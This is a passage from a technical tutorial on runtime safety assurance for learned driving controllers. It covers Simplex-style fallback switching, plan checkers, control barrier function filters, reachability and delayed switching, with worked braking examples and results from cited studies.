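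Many machines have no formula as simple as $v^2/12$. Phan and colleagues list three ways to run the test on them. If the machine's motion is fully predictable, the selector can simulate one step. If it isn't, the selector can compute the reachable set for one step and check that it lies inside $R$. A third, cruder method shrinks $R$ by the greatest distance the state can move in one step and calls the fallback whenever the state is outside the smaller region.

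### Returning control to the learned controller

The switching test keeps the car safe but can make the ride very jerky. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 36.0 metres from the obstacle, so it just fails the test. The fallback brakes for one step, which leaves the car at 19.4 m/s and 34.03 metres away. At that speed the test requires only 33.96 metres, so a learned controller can take over again.

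If that controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the car fails the next test with almost no margin left. It doesn't pass again until the fallback has braked it to about 0.4 m/s, 8 cm from the obstacle. A practical system therefore needs a stricter rule for giving control back than for taking it away.

Phan and colleagues tried one such rule on a simulated rover, a small disc with 32 distance sensors that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a clear heading and moves on. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network gets control back only when no obstacle is nearer than 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is how far the rover travels in five steps at top speed.

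An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically, used a different return rule. The system simulates what the network would do over a short period and returns control to the network if every command in that period would pass the test. The return rule does not affect safety as long as the state passes the switching test at the moment of return, because the test is repeated at every later step.

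Their system also retrains the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, which the rover does not execute, and a learning algorithm penalises every proposal that would have failed the test. The fallback intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover and drove for 70,974 steps in total.

Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs in which it proposed a command that failed the test fell from 100 before retraining to 8 after, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that layout. The safety proof still holds after retraining.

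The penalty appears to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each failing command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks produced failing commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own failing commands produced none.

### Checking a plan instead of proving a controller

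A fallback that brakes in a straight line is easy to verify, but one that steers through traffic is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. Their system always stores a safe plan, which is a list of commands ending in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. For a car, the plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. Each control step works as follows:

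1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner adds further commands to turn the proposal into a complete plan.
3. A checker simulates the plan or, if there are disturbances, computes its reachable set.
4. If the whole plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the system keeps the old one.
5. The car executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the car repeats it.

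The induction now concerns plans instead of states. The car must begin with a safe plan. If the stored plan is safe at one step, the rest of it is safe at the next, and the system only ever replaces it with another safe plan. The car therefore stays safe whatever the learned controller and the planner output. If the checker runs out of time, the system continues with the stored plan. Engineers need to verify only the checker and its model of the vehicle.

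On the dry road, the plan could be to accelerate for one step and then brake at 6 m/s² until the car stops. The checker would accept it if the gap exceeded 36.0 metres, the same threshold as in the original test. The method becomes useful for manoeuvres that have no formula for $R$.

A fixed list of commands can't react to a gust the way a controller can, so the reachable set tends to grow with the length of the plan. The checker may then reject a manoeuvre that a steering controller would have completed safely.

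A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem, but the learned controller would never drive. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that the learned controller keeps full control when its commands always leave some way to stay safe, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. These conditions are demanding for real software. In one of their simulations, imperfect neural networks flew F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the checker, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

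Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, keep a fallback that they verify in advance, but theirs can handle lane changes. The fallback in their system, Simplex-Drive, looks for a velocity outside every velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities at which the car would hit another vehicle if that vehicle kept its present velocity. This lets the car move around a slow vehicle instead of stopping behind it.

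Chen and colleagues report a correctness proof and say that their system always stayed safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic. But the basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that other vehicles hold their course, and drivers in dense traffic often change course.

### Looking one second ahead on a racing car

Musau and colleagues built a selector for the F1TENTH racing car that computes reachable sets while the car is driving. Every 0.05 s, a program takes the learned controller's command and computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second if it held that command. The fallback takes over if any box touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted position of another car. The program has 25 ms, so it starts with a rough calculation and repeats it while time remains, halving the time step each time because shorter steps give tighter boxes. The learned controller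 gets control back after 30 safe control periods, or 1.5 s, which acts as a dwell time.

This check is weaker than the switching test because it covers one second of learned driving but doesn't establish whether the fallback can keep the car safe after that. Musau and colleagues chose one second because the small car can stop in that time from below 1.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, the same check would let a car hold its speed until the obstacle was 20 metres away, although the car needs 33 metres to stop.

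The tests were simulated races, with five one-minute runs for each setting. One of the controllers was a neural network that steered from camera images. In the busiest races, on a track with obstacles, the network alone collided in 80% of runs at 1 m/s and in all runs at 1.5 m/s. With the fallback, it had no collisions at either speed. In races with one car fewer, the fallback reduced the collision rate from 100% to 40% at 1 m/s, but only to 80% at 1.5 m/s.

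In the races with fewer cars, a controller that steers towards the widest gap had no collisions at 0.5 m/s, but it collided in every run when the fallback was added. The fallback was the same gap-following program, limited to 0.3 m/s and set to stop if anything came within half a metre. The opponents drove at 0.5 m/s, so one possible cause is that they ran into the slower car from behind.

Musau and colleagues did not verify the fallback controller, and they acknowledge that a proof of safety would require verifying it. In later experiments, a longer lookahead eliminated the collisions, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

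Uncertainty about the car has a similar effect. When the selector used exact values for the parameters of the vehicle model, the camera network drove about 80% of the time. Its share fell to 45% with 30% uncertainty in those values, and to 1.6% with 45% uncertainty when the car also estimated its own position from its sensors. A wider range of possible vehicles makes the boxes larger, so they touch more walls.

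The computer also has to finish the check on time. In the simulations, at worst, nearly 3% of the calculations exceeded their 25 ms limit. The induction requires a completed test at every step, so a system has to treat a late result as a failed test or, like Black-Box Simplex, have a safe plan ready.

### A fallback that could not finish the route

In *Dynamic Simplex* (2023), Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested two-way switching in the CARLA simulator. The learned controller drove from camera images, and the fallback was CARLA's own autopilot. The selector decided when to call the fallback using a neural network that predicted each controller's speed and collision risk from earlier simulations. It weighed speed against risk, so a fast controller could stay in control despite some risk. Their design allowed for a verified switching test, but they ran the experiments without one.

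Returning control from the fallback involves more planning. The system simulates 500 possible futures over the next three stretches of road, including changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults, and penalizes frequent switching. It never returns control at an intersection, on a roundabout or during a lane change. The search doesn't have to be fast because the fallback is already driving.

Each design drove 30 times around each of four tracks. The learned controller never completed the first track, and the autopilot never completed the second. An older Simplex design, which could switch to the autopilot but not back, also failed all 30 runs on the second track. Dynamic Simplex finished all but one of its 120 runs. It was also faster than the one-way design, with a median time on the third track of 362 s, compared with 565 s.

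Its median safety score was the maximum of 1 on every track, so at least half the runs on each track were completed without a collision, though other runs may have crashed. On the second track, switching to the supposedly safer controller was the wrong decision, which is a warning about Simplex in general.

The designs differ mainly in what engineers must verify before the car drives:

| Design | What needs proof in advance | Check while driving |
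|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | Fallback, its region and the switching test | One step of the proposed command |
| Black-Box Simplex | Plan checker and vehicle model | A whole plan that ends in a safe state |
| Simplex-Drive | Velocity-obstacle fallback and switching logic | Conditions for switching |
| Reachability on F1TENTH | Fallback and reachability program; the fallback had no proof | One second of the proposed command |
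| Dynamic Simplex | Fallback and a separate safety check; the tests had neither | Predicted speed and collision risk |

### Stopping in traffic

The hardest assumption to justify is that a safe fallback exists. Stopping keeps the car safe indefinitely if the only hazard is a stationary obstacle ahead, but another driver may hit a car that stops in moving traffic.

Suppose another car is following at 20 m/s, and its driver needs one second to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the fallback also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of at least 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of just over 3 metres is enough, because the driver behind can brake harder than the car in front.

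But the gentler fallback needs twice the distance to stop. The switching test would then require 70.0 metres to the obstacle instead of 36.0, so the fallback would take over from the learned controllers much earlier. Even gentle braking is unsafe if the other driver follows at 2 metres, and the fallback can't prevent the other driver from following that closely.

A safety proof must allow for an obstacle just out of sight around a blind bend. If the car can see 25 metres ahead on a dry road, the switching test limits its speed to about 16.5 m/s (59 km/h). On a single-track road, an oncoming car may need half of that distance to stop, so the limit drops to about 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). This lower limit is enough only if the oncoming driver is equally careful.

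Stopping just beyond the bend endangers the next driver. At 20 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes as before, that driver needs 53 metres to stop but can't see the stopped car until it is 25 metres away.

Pulling over to the shoulder is often better than stopping in the lane, but its success depends more on what other drivers do. For this reason, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) combines a fallback that stops the car on the shoulder with one that only avoids collisions. The proof of safety holds even if other cars change speed, but the proof that the car reaches the shoulder assumes they keep a constant speed.

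In one simulated run, the automated car was travelling at 14 m/s among three cars at 10 m/s, with the stopping place 180 metres ahead. One of the other cars braked while the automated car was accelerating to pull over. The simpler fallback then braked in the lane and returned control to the pull-over fallback once the other car had finished braking. Using the two fallbacks this way is sensible, although a car that brakes in its lane could still be hit from behind.

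No fallback controller can prevent every crash. Musau and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that swerves into the car's path too abruptly for any response to avoid a collision. Ruling out all such situations would require predicting the behavior of other road users indefinitely far ahead. Safety proofs for traffic therefore assume limits on how other drivers behave, and they guarantee nothing when a driver exceeds those limits.

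### Safe driving on the wrong route

A car can pass every switching test and still go to the wrong place. If the selector picks the right-turn network at a junction where the route goes left, the fallback will not intervene as long as the turn is safe.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this problem in a motorway simulator. Each trip had required checkpoints, restricted areas and a fuel budget. They inserted faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel, and they ran each method 108 times.

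Without any protection, the car completed 44% of the trips. A Simplex system adapted from the work of Chen and colleagues also completed 44% and detected none of the faulty commands. This is unsurprising because the system checks for unsafe driving, not missed checkpoints.

Tsai and Hariri added a monitor that predicts the car's motion and its progress on the trip, and rejects a command if either prediction shows a problem within a few steps. The success rate rose to 73%, and the share of trips that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test with a pretrained driving network, success rose from 28% to 75%, compared with 25% for the adapted Simplex system.

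With this monitor, 52% of trips succeeded when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. The switching test can look just one step ahead because $R$ already covers the later steps, but the monitor needs to look further because it has no certified region from which the car can always complete its trip. In runs without faults, however, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of sound commands with one step and 8% with four.

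The fallback, which slows down and follows the lane, had intervened in all 30 of the remaining failures but could not restore the trip. Of those runs, 24 also failed on local driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that better recovery is now more important than better detection. The 24 safety failures also suggest that the fallback was not reliable enough even for its basic task.

### Adding a recovery planner

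*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that tries to resume the trip instead of only stopping the car. A driving network proposes paths, and a rule-based verifier scores them on criteria including collisions, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The verifier checks the resulting path, and the model can revise its choice if it fails.

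In Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations, the full system raised the success rate of a driving network called SparseDriveV2 from 63.4% to 83.4%. The team also added the components one at a time:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of road users and obstacles | 74.0% | 0.050 |
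| With the recovery planner | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The verifier prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often. The recovery planner completed more routes, but it had nearly three times as many collisions as the version that just braked when no path passed the check, since driving around a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it. Choosing recovery manoeuvres at random was worse than braking on both measures, with 73.0% success and 0.210 collisions per route.

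Perception errors cause some of the remaining failures. When the simulator gave the verifier the true positions of everything in the scene, success rose to 90.3%, but collisions still averaged 0.110 per route. The verifier therefore can't guarantee safety even with perfect information about the present scene.

The vision-language model also takes seconds to respond, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres every second. A verified fallback could slow or stop the car during that time. The recovery planner's commands would then go through the same switching test as any learned controller's, and the induction would cover them too, as long as the fallback is safe in that traffic.

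## One safety filter for every controller's commands

When a command fails the switching test, the fallback takes over completely, even if the commanded braking was only slightly too weak. A safety filter instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe, and the learned controller stays in control.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a simulation equivalent to a car accelerating towards a wall. The switching system went straight from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter intervened gradually and kept slightly further from the limit.

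### The barrier condition

Most filters of this kind rely on a control barrier function $h$, which assigns a number to every state. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative elsewhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy a condition that, in its simplest form, is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

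Under this condition, $h$ can fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. The condition implies $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. Some earlier methods did not let $h$ fall anywhere, which would stop a car from approaching an obstacle even at a safe speed.

For $h$ to qualify as a control barrier function, the vehicle must be able to execute at least one command that meets the condition in every safe state. The filter then looks for the one closest to the learned controller's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

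$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x, u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands the car can execute. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues cite similar controllers on a walking robot and on scale cars that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second.

### A filtered braking command

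On the dry road, the barrier function can be the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/12$. If the car brakes at $a$, then $d$ changes at the rate $-v$ and $v$ at the rate $-a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{va}{6}, \qquad \text{and the condition becomes} \qquad a \ge 6\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 43.3 metres from the obstacle, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. Then $h$ is 10 metres and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the learned controller's command is to hold speed, the filter replaces it with braking at 3 m/s². The filter would leave a command to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. After one step of braking at 3 m/s², the car is travelling at 19.7 m/s, 41.3 metres from the obstacle, and $h$ has fallen to 9.0 metres.

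The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 20 m/s, it accepts a command unchanged if the gap is at least as large as shown here:

| Proposed command | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 60.0 m | 38.7 m | 36.0 m |
| Hold speed | 53.3 m | 37.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 43.3 m | 35.3 m | 34.3 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |

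In the last column, with steps of 0.1 s and $\alpha = 10$, the filter only requires $h$ to be at least zero after the next step, the same condition the switching test checks for a proposed command. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a smoother ride, but the filter then interferes with commands that would have been safe for some time.

### Why switching does no harm

The condition depends on the car's state and the command, not on which controller proposed the command. If the selector switches from the dry controller to the wet one, the wet controller's first command goes through the same filter, and $h$ continues from its current value. The bound $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$ therefore holds for any number of controllers and any selector. As with the switching test, the selector needs no dwell time.

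The theorem by Ames and colleagues covers commands that vary continuously with the state, but a switch can make the command jump. This gap is minor because the car's position and speed don't jump, so $h$ starts each interval between switches at the value where it ended the last. The proof can therefore be applied to each interval separately, provided there are only finitely many switches in any finite time. A selector that acts every 0.1 s meets this condition because it can switch at most ten times a second.

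Hobbs and colleagues point out that keeping the filter independent of the controller lets engineers retrain a network or add another without repeating the safety proof.

The filter doesn't make the controllers work well together, though. The firm and gentle steering controllers from the discussion of dwell time can still turn a 10 cm error into ever wider swings. Ames and colleagues also built a barrier function for lane keeping, which compares the room left at the side of the lane with the distance the car needs to stop drifting sideways. A filter using their 0.9-metre limit could stop the swings from growing beyond that limit, but the car might keep weaving within it.

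### What the proof assumes

**The model's error has a known limit.** Hobbs and colleagues require the condition to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. If that set has flat sides, like a box, checking its corners is enough. Suppose the brakes may deliver up to 0.5 m/s² less than commanded. The barrier function must then be calculated with maximum braking of 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², so the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 33.3 to 36.4 metres, and the filter adds 0.5 m/s² to the braking it requires.

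Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied how well the guarantee holds under small model errors in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. The condition forces $h$ to rise when it is negative, which brings a disturbed system back into the safe set. But the system can return only if it has unused control authority. With $h = d - v^2/12$, a car outside the safe set would have to brake harder than 6 m/s², which the road doesn't allow.

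The filter can guarantee safety only if the actuators are strong enough to meet its barrier condition. Ames and colleagues first tried a barrier function based on the rule that drivers should stay 1.8 s behind the car in front. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and a car moving at speed $v$, it is $h = d - 1.8v$. At 20 m/s and 36 metres, $h$ is zero and the condition requires braking at $20/1.8 \approx 11.1$ m/s², almost twice what the dry road allows. No available command would meet the condition, although the car could still stop in 33.3 metres. In their simulation the filter exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration, so they designed new barrier functions around the available braking force.

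Several conditions can also conflict. If cornering uses 3.6 m/s² of the tyres' 6 m/s² limit, only $\sqrt{6^2 - 3.6^2} = 4.8$ m/s² remains for braking, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 41.7 metres. A filter that checked separately for staying in the lane and avoiding an obstacle could find a command that satisfies each condition, even when no single command satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether a filter will always have a solution, but only for linear systems.

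**The filter updates fast enough.** The condition applies at an instant, but the car holds each command for 0.1 s. For braking commands in the example, $h$ after one step is at least $(1 - 0.1\alpha)$ times its previous value, so the car stays safe if $\alpha$ is at most 10. With $\alpha = 20$, the filter would let the car hold 20 m/s with a gap of 34.3 metres. One step later the gap would be 32.3 metres, a metre less than the car needs to stop. Accelerating at 2 m/s² can reduce $h$ by a further 1.3 cm per step, so the filter also needs a small margin.

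The same barrier function $h$ must apply before and after the selector changes controllers. *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Switching Systems* (2024) uses a single barrier function for a system whose dynamics also switch, and requires the barrier condition to hold in every mode. Such a function is the safety counterpart of a common Lyapunov function.

### When each controller brings its own barrier function

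Suppose the dry controller has the barrier function $h_{\text{dry}} = d - v^2/12$ and the wet controller has $h_{\text{wet}} = d - v^2/6$. At $v = 20$ m/s and $d = 50$ metres, $h_{\text{dry}}$ is 16.7 metres and $h_{\text{wet}}$ is −16.7 metres. If the selector switches to the wet controller and its barrier function, the car starts outside the new safe set, so the guarantee no longer applies.

With $\alpha = 1$, the new condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s². On a dry road, the car can brake that hard and return to the wet controller's safe set. If the road has just turned wet, the car can brake at only 3 m/s², so the filter has no solution and the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h.

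In *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, Jiang and Clark (2026) prove that a system can switch barrier functions safely under two main conditions. First, the state must always lie in the safe set of the current barrier function, and some command must strictly satisfy that function's condition. Second, the system must switch only finitely many times in any finite period. The same induction used for certified regions then shows that the car stays in the union of the safe sets.

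To prevent endless switching, one of their rules uses two thresholds. The filter drops a barrier function only when even the best command barely meets its condition, and adopts another only if some command meets the new condition by a larger margin. The car must then move a minimum distance before that margin can shrink enough for another switch. This is also hysteresis, but it applies to the filter's barrier function, which need not change when the selector changes controllers.

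*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (2024) follows a similar principle and lets the state leave one safe set only at boundary points that lie in another. In *SafeSpace* (2026), Ong, van Wijk and colleagues avoid switching by joining the sets in a single continuous filter. This requires an extra compatibility condition, because each barrier function guarantees a suitable command only within its own set. They tested the method on simulated spacecraft, where weak thrusters make each safe set small.

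### Averaging safe commands

A filter can make it safe to average two controllers' outputs. In the models that Ames and colleagues use, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the command. If the car's own limits form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, the admissible commands do too, so any weighted average of two admissible commands is admissible. In the braking example, where the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more, averaging 3 and 5 m/s² gives 4 m/s², which is safe.

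It matters little for safety whether the system filters both commands and then averages the results, or averages the commands and then filters the average. But averaging without filtering before or after can fail, as in the earlier wet-road example.

Averaging also fails when the safe commands form two separate groups. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop, with empty lanes on both sides. It will reach the obstacle in 1.5 s and must move 2 metres sideways to get past, which requires a sideways acceleration of at least $2 \times 2/1.5^2 \approx 1.8$ m/s² to the left or right. Swerving at 2 m/s² in either direction is safe, but averaging the two commands sends the car straight into the obstacle.

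A single smooth barrier function can't represent the choice between passing on the left and passing on the right, because at each moment it allows only a convex set of commands. Engineers could use a separate barrier function for each side, but a filter that enforced both when the car was exactly in the middle would require it to steer left and right at once. Jiang and Clark mention such excessive constraints as a weakness of earlier methods, and their filter enforces only one barrier function at a time. With this filter, the car would commit to one side, and that side's barrier function would apply to every controller's commands.

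### Two other ways to build a filter

Finding a good $h$ is usually the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from the vehicle model. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far a state is from failure, such as the gap to the obstacle. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest $\ell$ that the car will experience from state $x$ if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. The computation works backwards in time:

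$$V_k(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}(F(x, u, w))\right\}.$$

States with $V > 0$ are those from which the car can avoid failure. On the dry road without disturbances, the car's best response is to brake at 6 m/s², which leaves a gap of $d - v^2/12$ when it stops, so $V$ is the same as $h$ in the braking example.

The method finds the largest possible safe set, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and $10^{16}$ for eight. A neural network can approximate $V$ without a grid, but the safety proof is lost. Similarly, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a learned version of its filter for fast computation, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

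A predictive filter does more of its computation while the car is driving. Like Black-Box Simplex, it simulates a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject the plan, whereas the filter described by Hobbs and colleagues calculates how changing the current command would affect the simulated path and adjusts the command accordingly.

Engineers then don't need to compute a large safe set in advance, and they can update the model without starting again. However, predictions become less accurate over longer manoeuvres, and the simulation normally checks only certain moments. Stopping from 20 m/s on the dry road takes 3.3 s, so a filter that checks every 0.1 s would need about 33 checks.

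### One learned certificate for many tracks and levels of grip

All these filters need a model of the road, and a wet surface changes the safe set. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to approximate $V$ for a range of contexts. Its inputs are the car's state, the shape of the track ahead, the grip and the size of the disturbances to allow for. The track shape is a set of points along the left and right boundaries, one per metre for 254 metres, and the grip is a single friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0.

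The vehicle model has eight state variables, and the network learned $V$ by working backwards over 12 s. While the car is driving, the filter tests 129 candidate commands, including the original, by predicting the state each would lead to. It keeps the commands that meet a barrier condition for the next step and applies the one closest to the original. If none meets the condition, a recovery controller that the team trained together with $V$ takes over.

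In simulation, a controller that the team deliberately tuned to drive too fast left the track in every run. With the filter, it stayed on the track in all 30 runs on 11 tracks not used in training. The filter changed 74.2% of the controller's commands, compared with 74.1% for certificates trained separately for each track, and the average speed was only 0.09 m/s lower.

There were also no departures at any of the six grip levels tested, from 0.4 to 2.0, as long as the filter received the correct grip value. A certificate trained only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in a third to more than half of the runs even at higher grip.

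The team then tested the filter on a full-size electric car on dry pavement. A professional driver tried to steer the car out of a marked corridor at speeds up to 20.8 m/s and never succeeded. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands, and near the limit it often steered in the opposite direction. It also kept an autonomous racing controller inside the corridor. These results support the idea that one filter can handle commands from very different sources, but the team did not test switching between learned controllers during a run.

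Sahin and colleagues describe their certificate as uncertified, because the network only approximates $V$ and they report test results instead of a proof. Their safety condition covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the boundary without counting as a violation. The condition doesn't include obstacles or other vehicles.

The calculation of $V$ holds the context fixed for the full 12 s. The filter can prepare for a bend because the track ahead is one of its inputs, but a single number for grip can't represent a dry road that turns wet in 50 metres. Even if the filter received the correct grip at every moment, its estimate of $V$ could drop from safe to unsafe when the car reached the wet surface.

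A wrong grip value is also dangerous. In simulation, the filter tolerated errors of about 0.10, but at a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.30 in either direction made the car leave the track in roughly 90% of runs. If braking at 6 and 3 m/s² uses all the available grip, the dry and wet roads in the running example differ in grip by about 0.31. The wet road's grip would also be about 0.31, below the range the network trained on.

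## What happens when the context is wrong, late or unknown

The selector, the fallback controller and the safety filter all rely on an estimate of the context, so a wrong, late or missing estimate can undermine all three. Wrong grip values, for example, undermined Sahin and colleagues' filter.

### Misread contexts

Let $\hat\xi$ be the estimate when the true context is $\xi$, and let $q(\hat\xi \mid \xi)$ be the confusion rate, the share of runs in context $\xi$ that the context model labels $\hat\xi$. The selector then uses the controller $\pi(\hat\xi)$, but the risk depends on the true context. Adding up all the possible labels gives

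$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \xi) = \sum_{\hat\xi} q(\hat\xi \mid \xi)\; p(\pi(\hat\xi), \xi).$$

Take much better controllers than the ones assumed earlier. The right one fails in 0.1% of rainy runs, the wrong one in 10%, and the context model misses the rain in 5% of rainy runs. The total is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.6\%,$$

six times the intended figure. A better rain controller would barely help, because the missed runs alone contribute 0.5%. To get the total down to 0.2%, the context model could miss the rain in only about 1% of rainy runs.

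The same calculation applies to regret. In this example, a selector with zero regret when it knows the context has an overall regret of about 0.5 percentage points. The effect of confusing two contexts depends on the controllers, and it can be almost zero, as with the two hard-rain settings that Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' selector mixed up.

The formula assumes that misread runs are no harder than other runs in that context. This may be optimistic, since the spray that hides the road surface from the camera also makes driving harder. If the wrong controller fails in 30% of the runs in which the model misses the rain, the total rises to 1.6%.

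Combining several camera frames can correct most independent errors, but errors in successive frames often have a common cause, such as dirt on the lens. If the model misses rain in 5% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over nine frames misses it with a probability of about 0.003%. If dirt hides the rain for the whole of 4% of rainy runs, however, voting cannot correct those runs, and the violation probability stays at about 0.5%.

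For errors with variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two frames, the average over $n$ frames has variance

$$s^2 \left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, even an unlimited number of frames reduces the variance by only a fifth. Voting also takes time. With frames 0.1 s apart, the nine-frame vote changes its result about half a second after the road turns wet.

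### Late switches

Control theorists call switching asynchronous when the controller changes later than the system it controls. *Asynchronously switched control of switched linear systems with average dwell time* (2010) derived the minimum average dwell time from the longest delay and the rates at which the Lyapunov function can grow and fall. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A novel Lyapunov function for a non-weighted L2 gain*, call that work seminal and say that asynchronous switching can arise because detecting a change takes time.

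The calculation extends the earlier one for dwell time. Suppose the road changes and the old controller stays in command for another $d$ seconds (here $d$ is a delay, not a distance). During the mismatch, $V$ may grow at a rate $\eta$. The right controller then takes over, and $V$ falls at a rate $\lambda$ for the remaining $\tau - d$ seconds. Including the jump of at most $\mu$, the value at the end of the stay is at most

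$$\mu\, e^{\eta d}\, e^{-\lambda(\tau - d)}$$

times the value at the start. It is no higher than at the start if

$$\tau \ge \frac{\ln \mu + (\lambda + \eta)\, d}{\lambda}.$$

With $\mu = 4$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 2$ per second, a delay of 0.5 s raises the dwell time from 1.39 s to 2.89 s. The increase is three times the delay because the right controller has to undo the growth during the delay as well as replace the decay that would have happened in that time.

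Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Stability of Asynchronous Switched Systems with Sequence-based Average Dwell Time Approaches*, prove the same formula for the average dwell time, then refine it by giving each ordered pair of modes its own delay, growth rate and jump. This suits a car, since driving too cautiously after a wet road has dried is less dangerous than driving too fast after a dry road has turned wet. If the change from wet to dry has a delay of 0.2 s and a growth rate of 0.5 per second, it needs a dwell time of only 1.69 s.

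However, the proof now requires the road surface to stay the same for 2.89 s. A selector can delay a change of controller, but it can't control when the surface changes. If wet and dry patches alternate every 40 metres, a car at 20 m/s meets a new surface every 2 s and the proof no longer applies. It would apply again below about 13.8 m/s, provided $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\mu$ stayed the same at the lower speed.

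Yuan and colleagues use a Lyapunov function that doesn't jump when the road changes, because the same controller is still running. It can jump only when the right controller takes over, and only downward. This removes $\ln \mu$ from the formula and would reduce the example's dwell time to just over 1.5 s if the two rates stayed the same. They may not, because the functions have to satisfy stricter conditions. The method also assumes a known maximum delay, which is hard to justify for a camera that has to recognise a wet road.

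If all modes share a common Lyapunov function $V$, only the total time spent in mismatch matters. *Stability analysis of sampled-data switched systems with quantization* (2015) uses this to prove stability without a dwell-time condition. In the simplest case, $V$ shrinks in the long run if the share of time in mismatch stays below $\lambda/(\lambda+\eta)$, which is a third in the example.

A system that is stable over the long run can still swing dangerously in the short run. In the example, $V$ can grow by a factor of $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ during the delay, on top of the fourfold jump. To stay within 80 cm of the lane centre, a car would have to be within about 24 cm of it whenever the road might change, compared with 40 cm without the delay.

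The limit on the delay is easier to calculate for the obstacle. In the earlier case, where the road turns wet 80 metres before the obstacle, the car had just over 13 metres to spare, which it would cover in 0.67 s at 20 m/s. The nine-frame vote would use up most of that time.

### A fallback set for the wrong road

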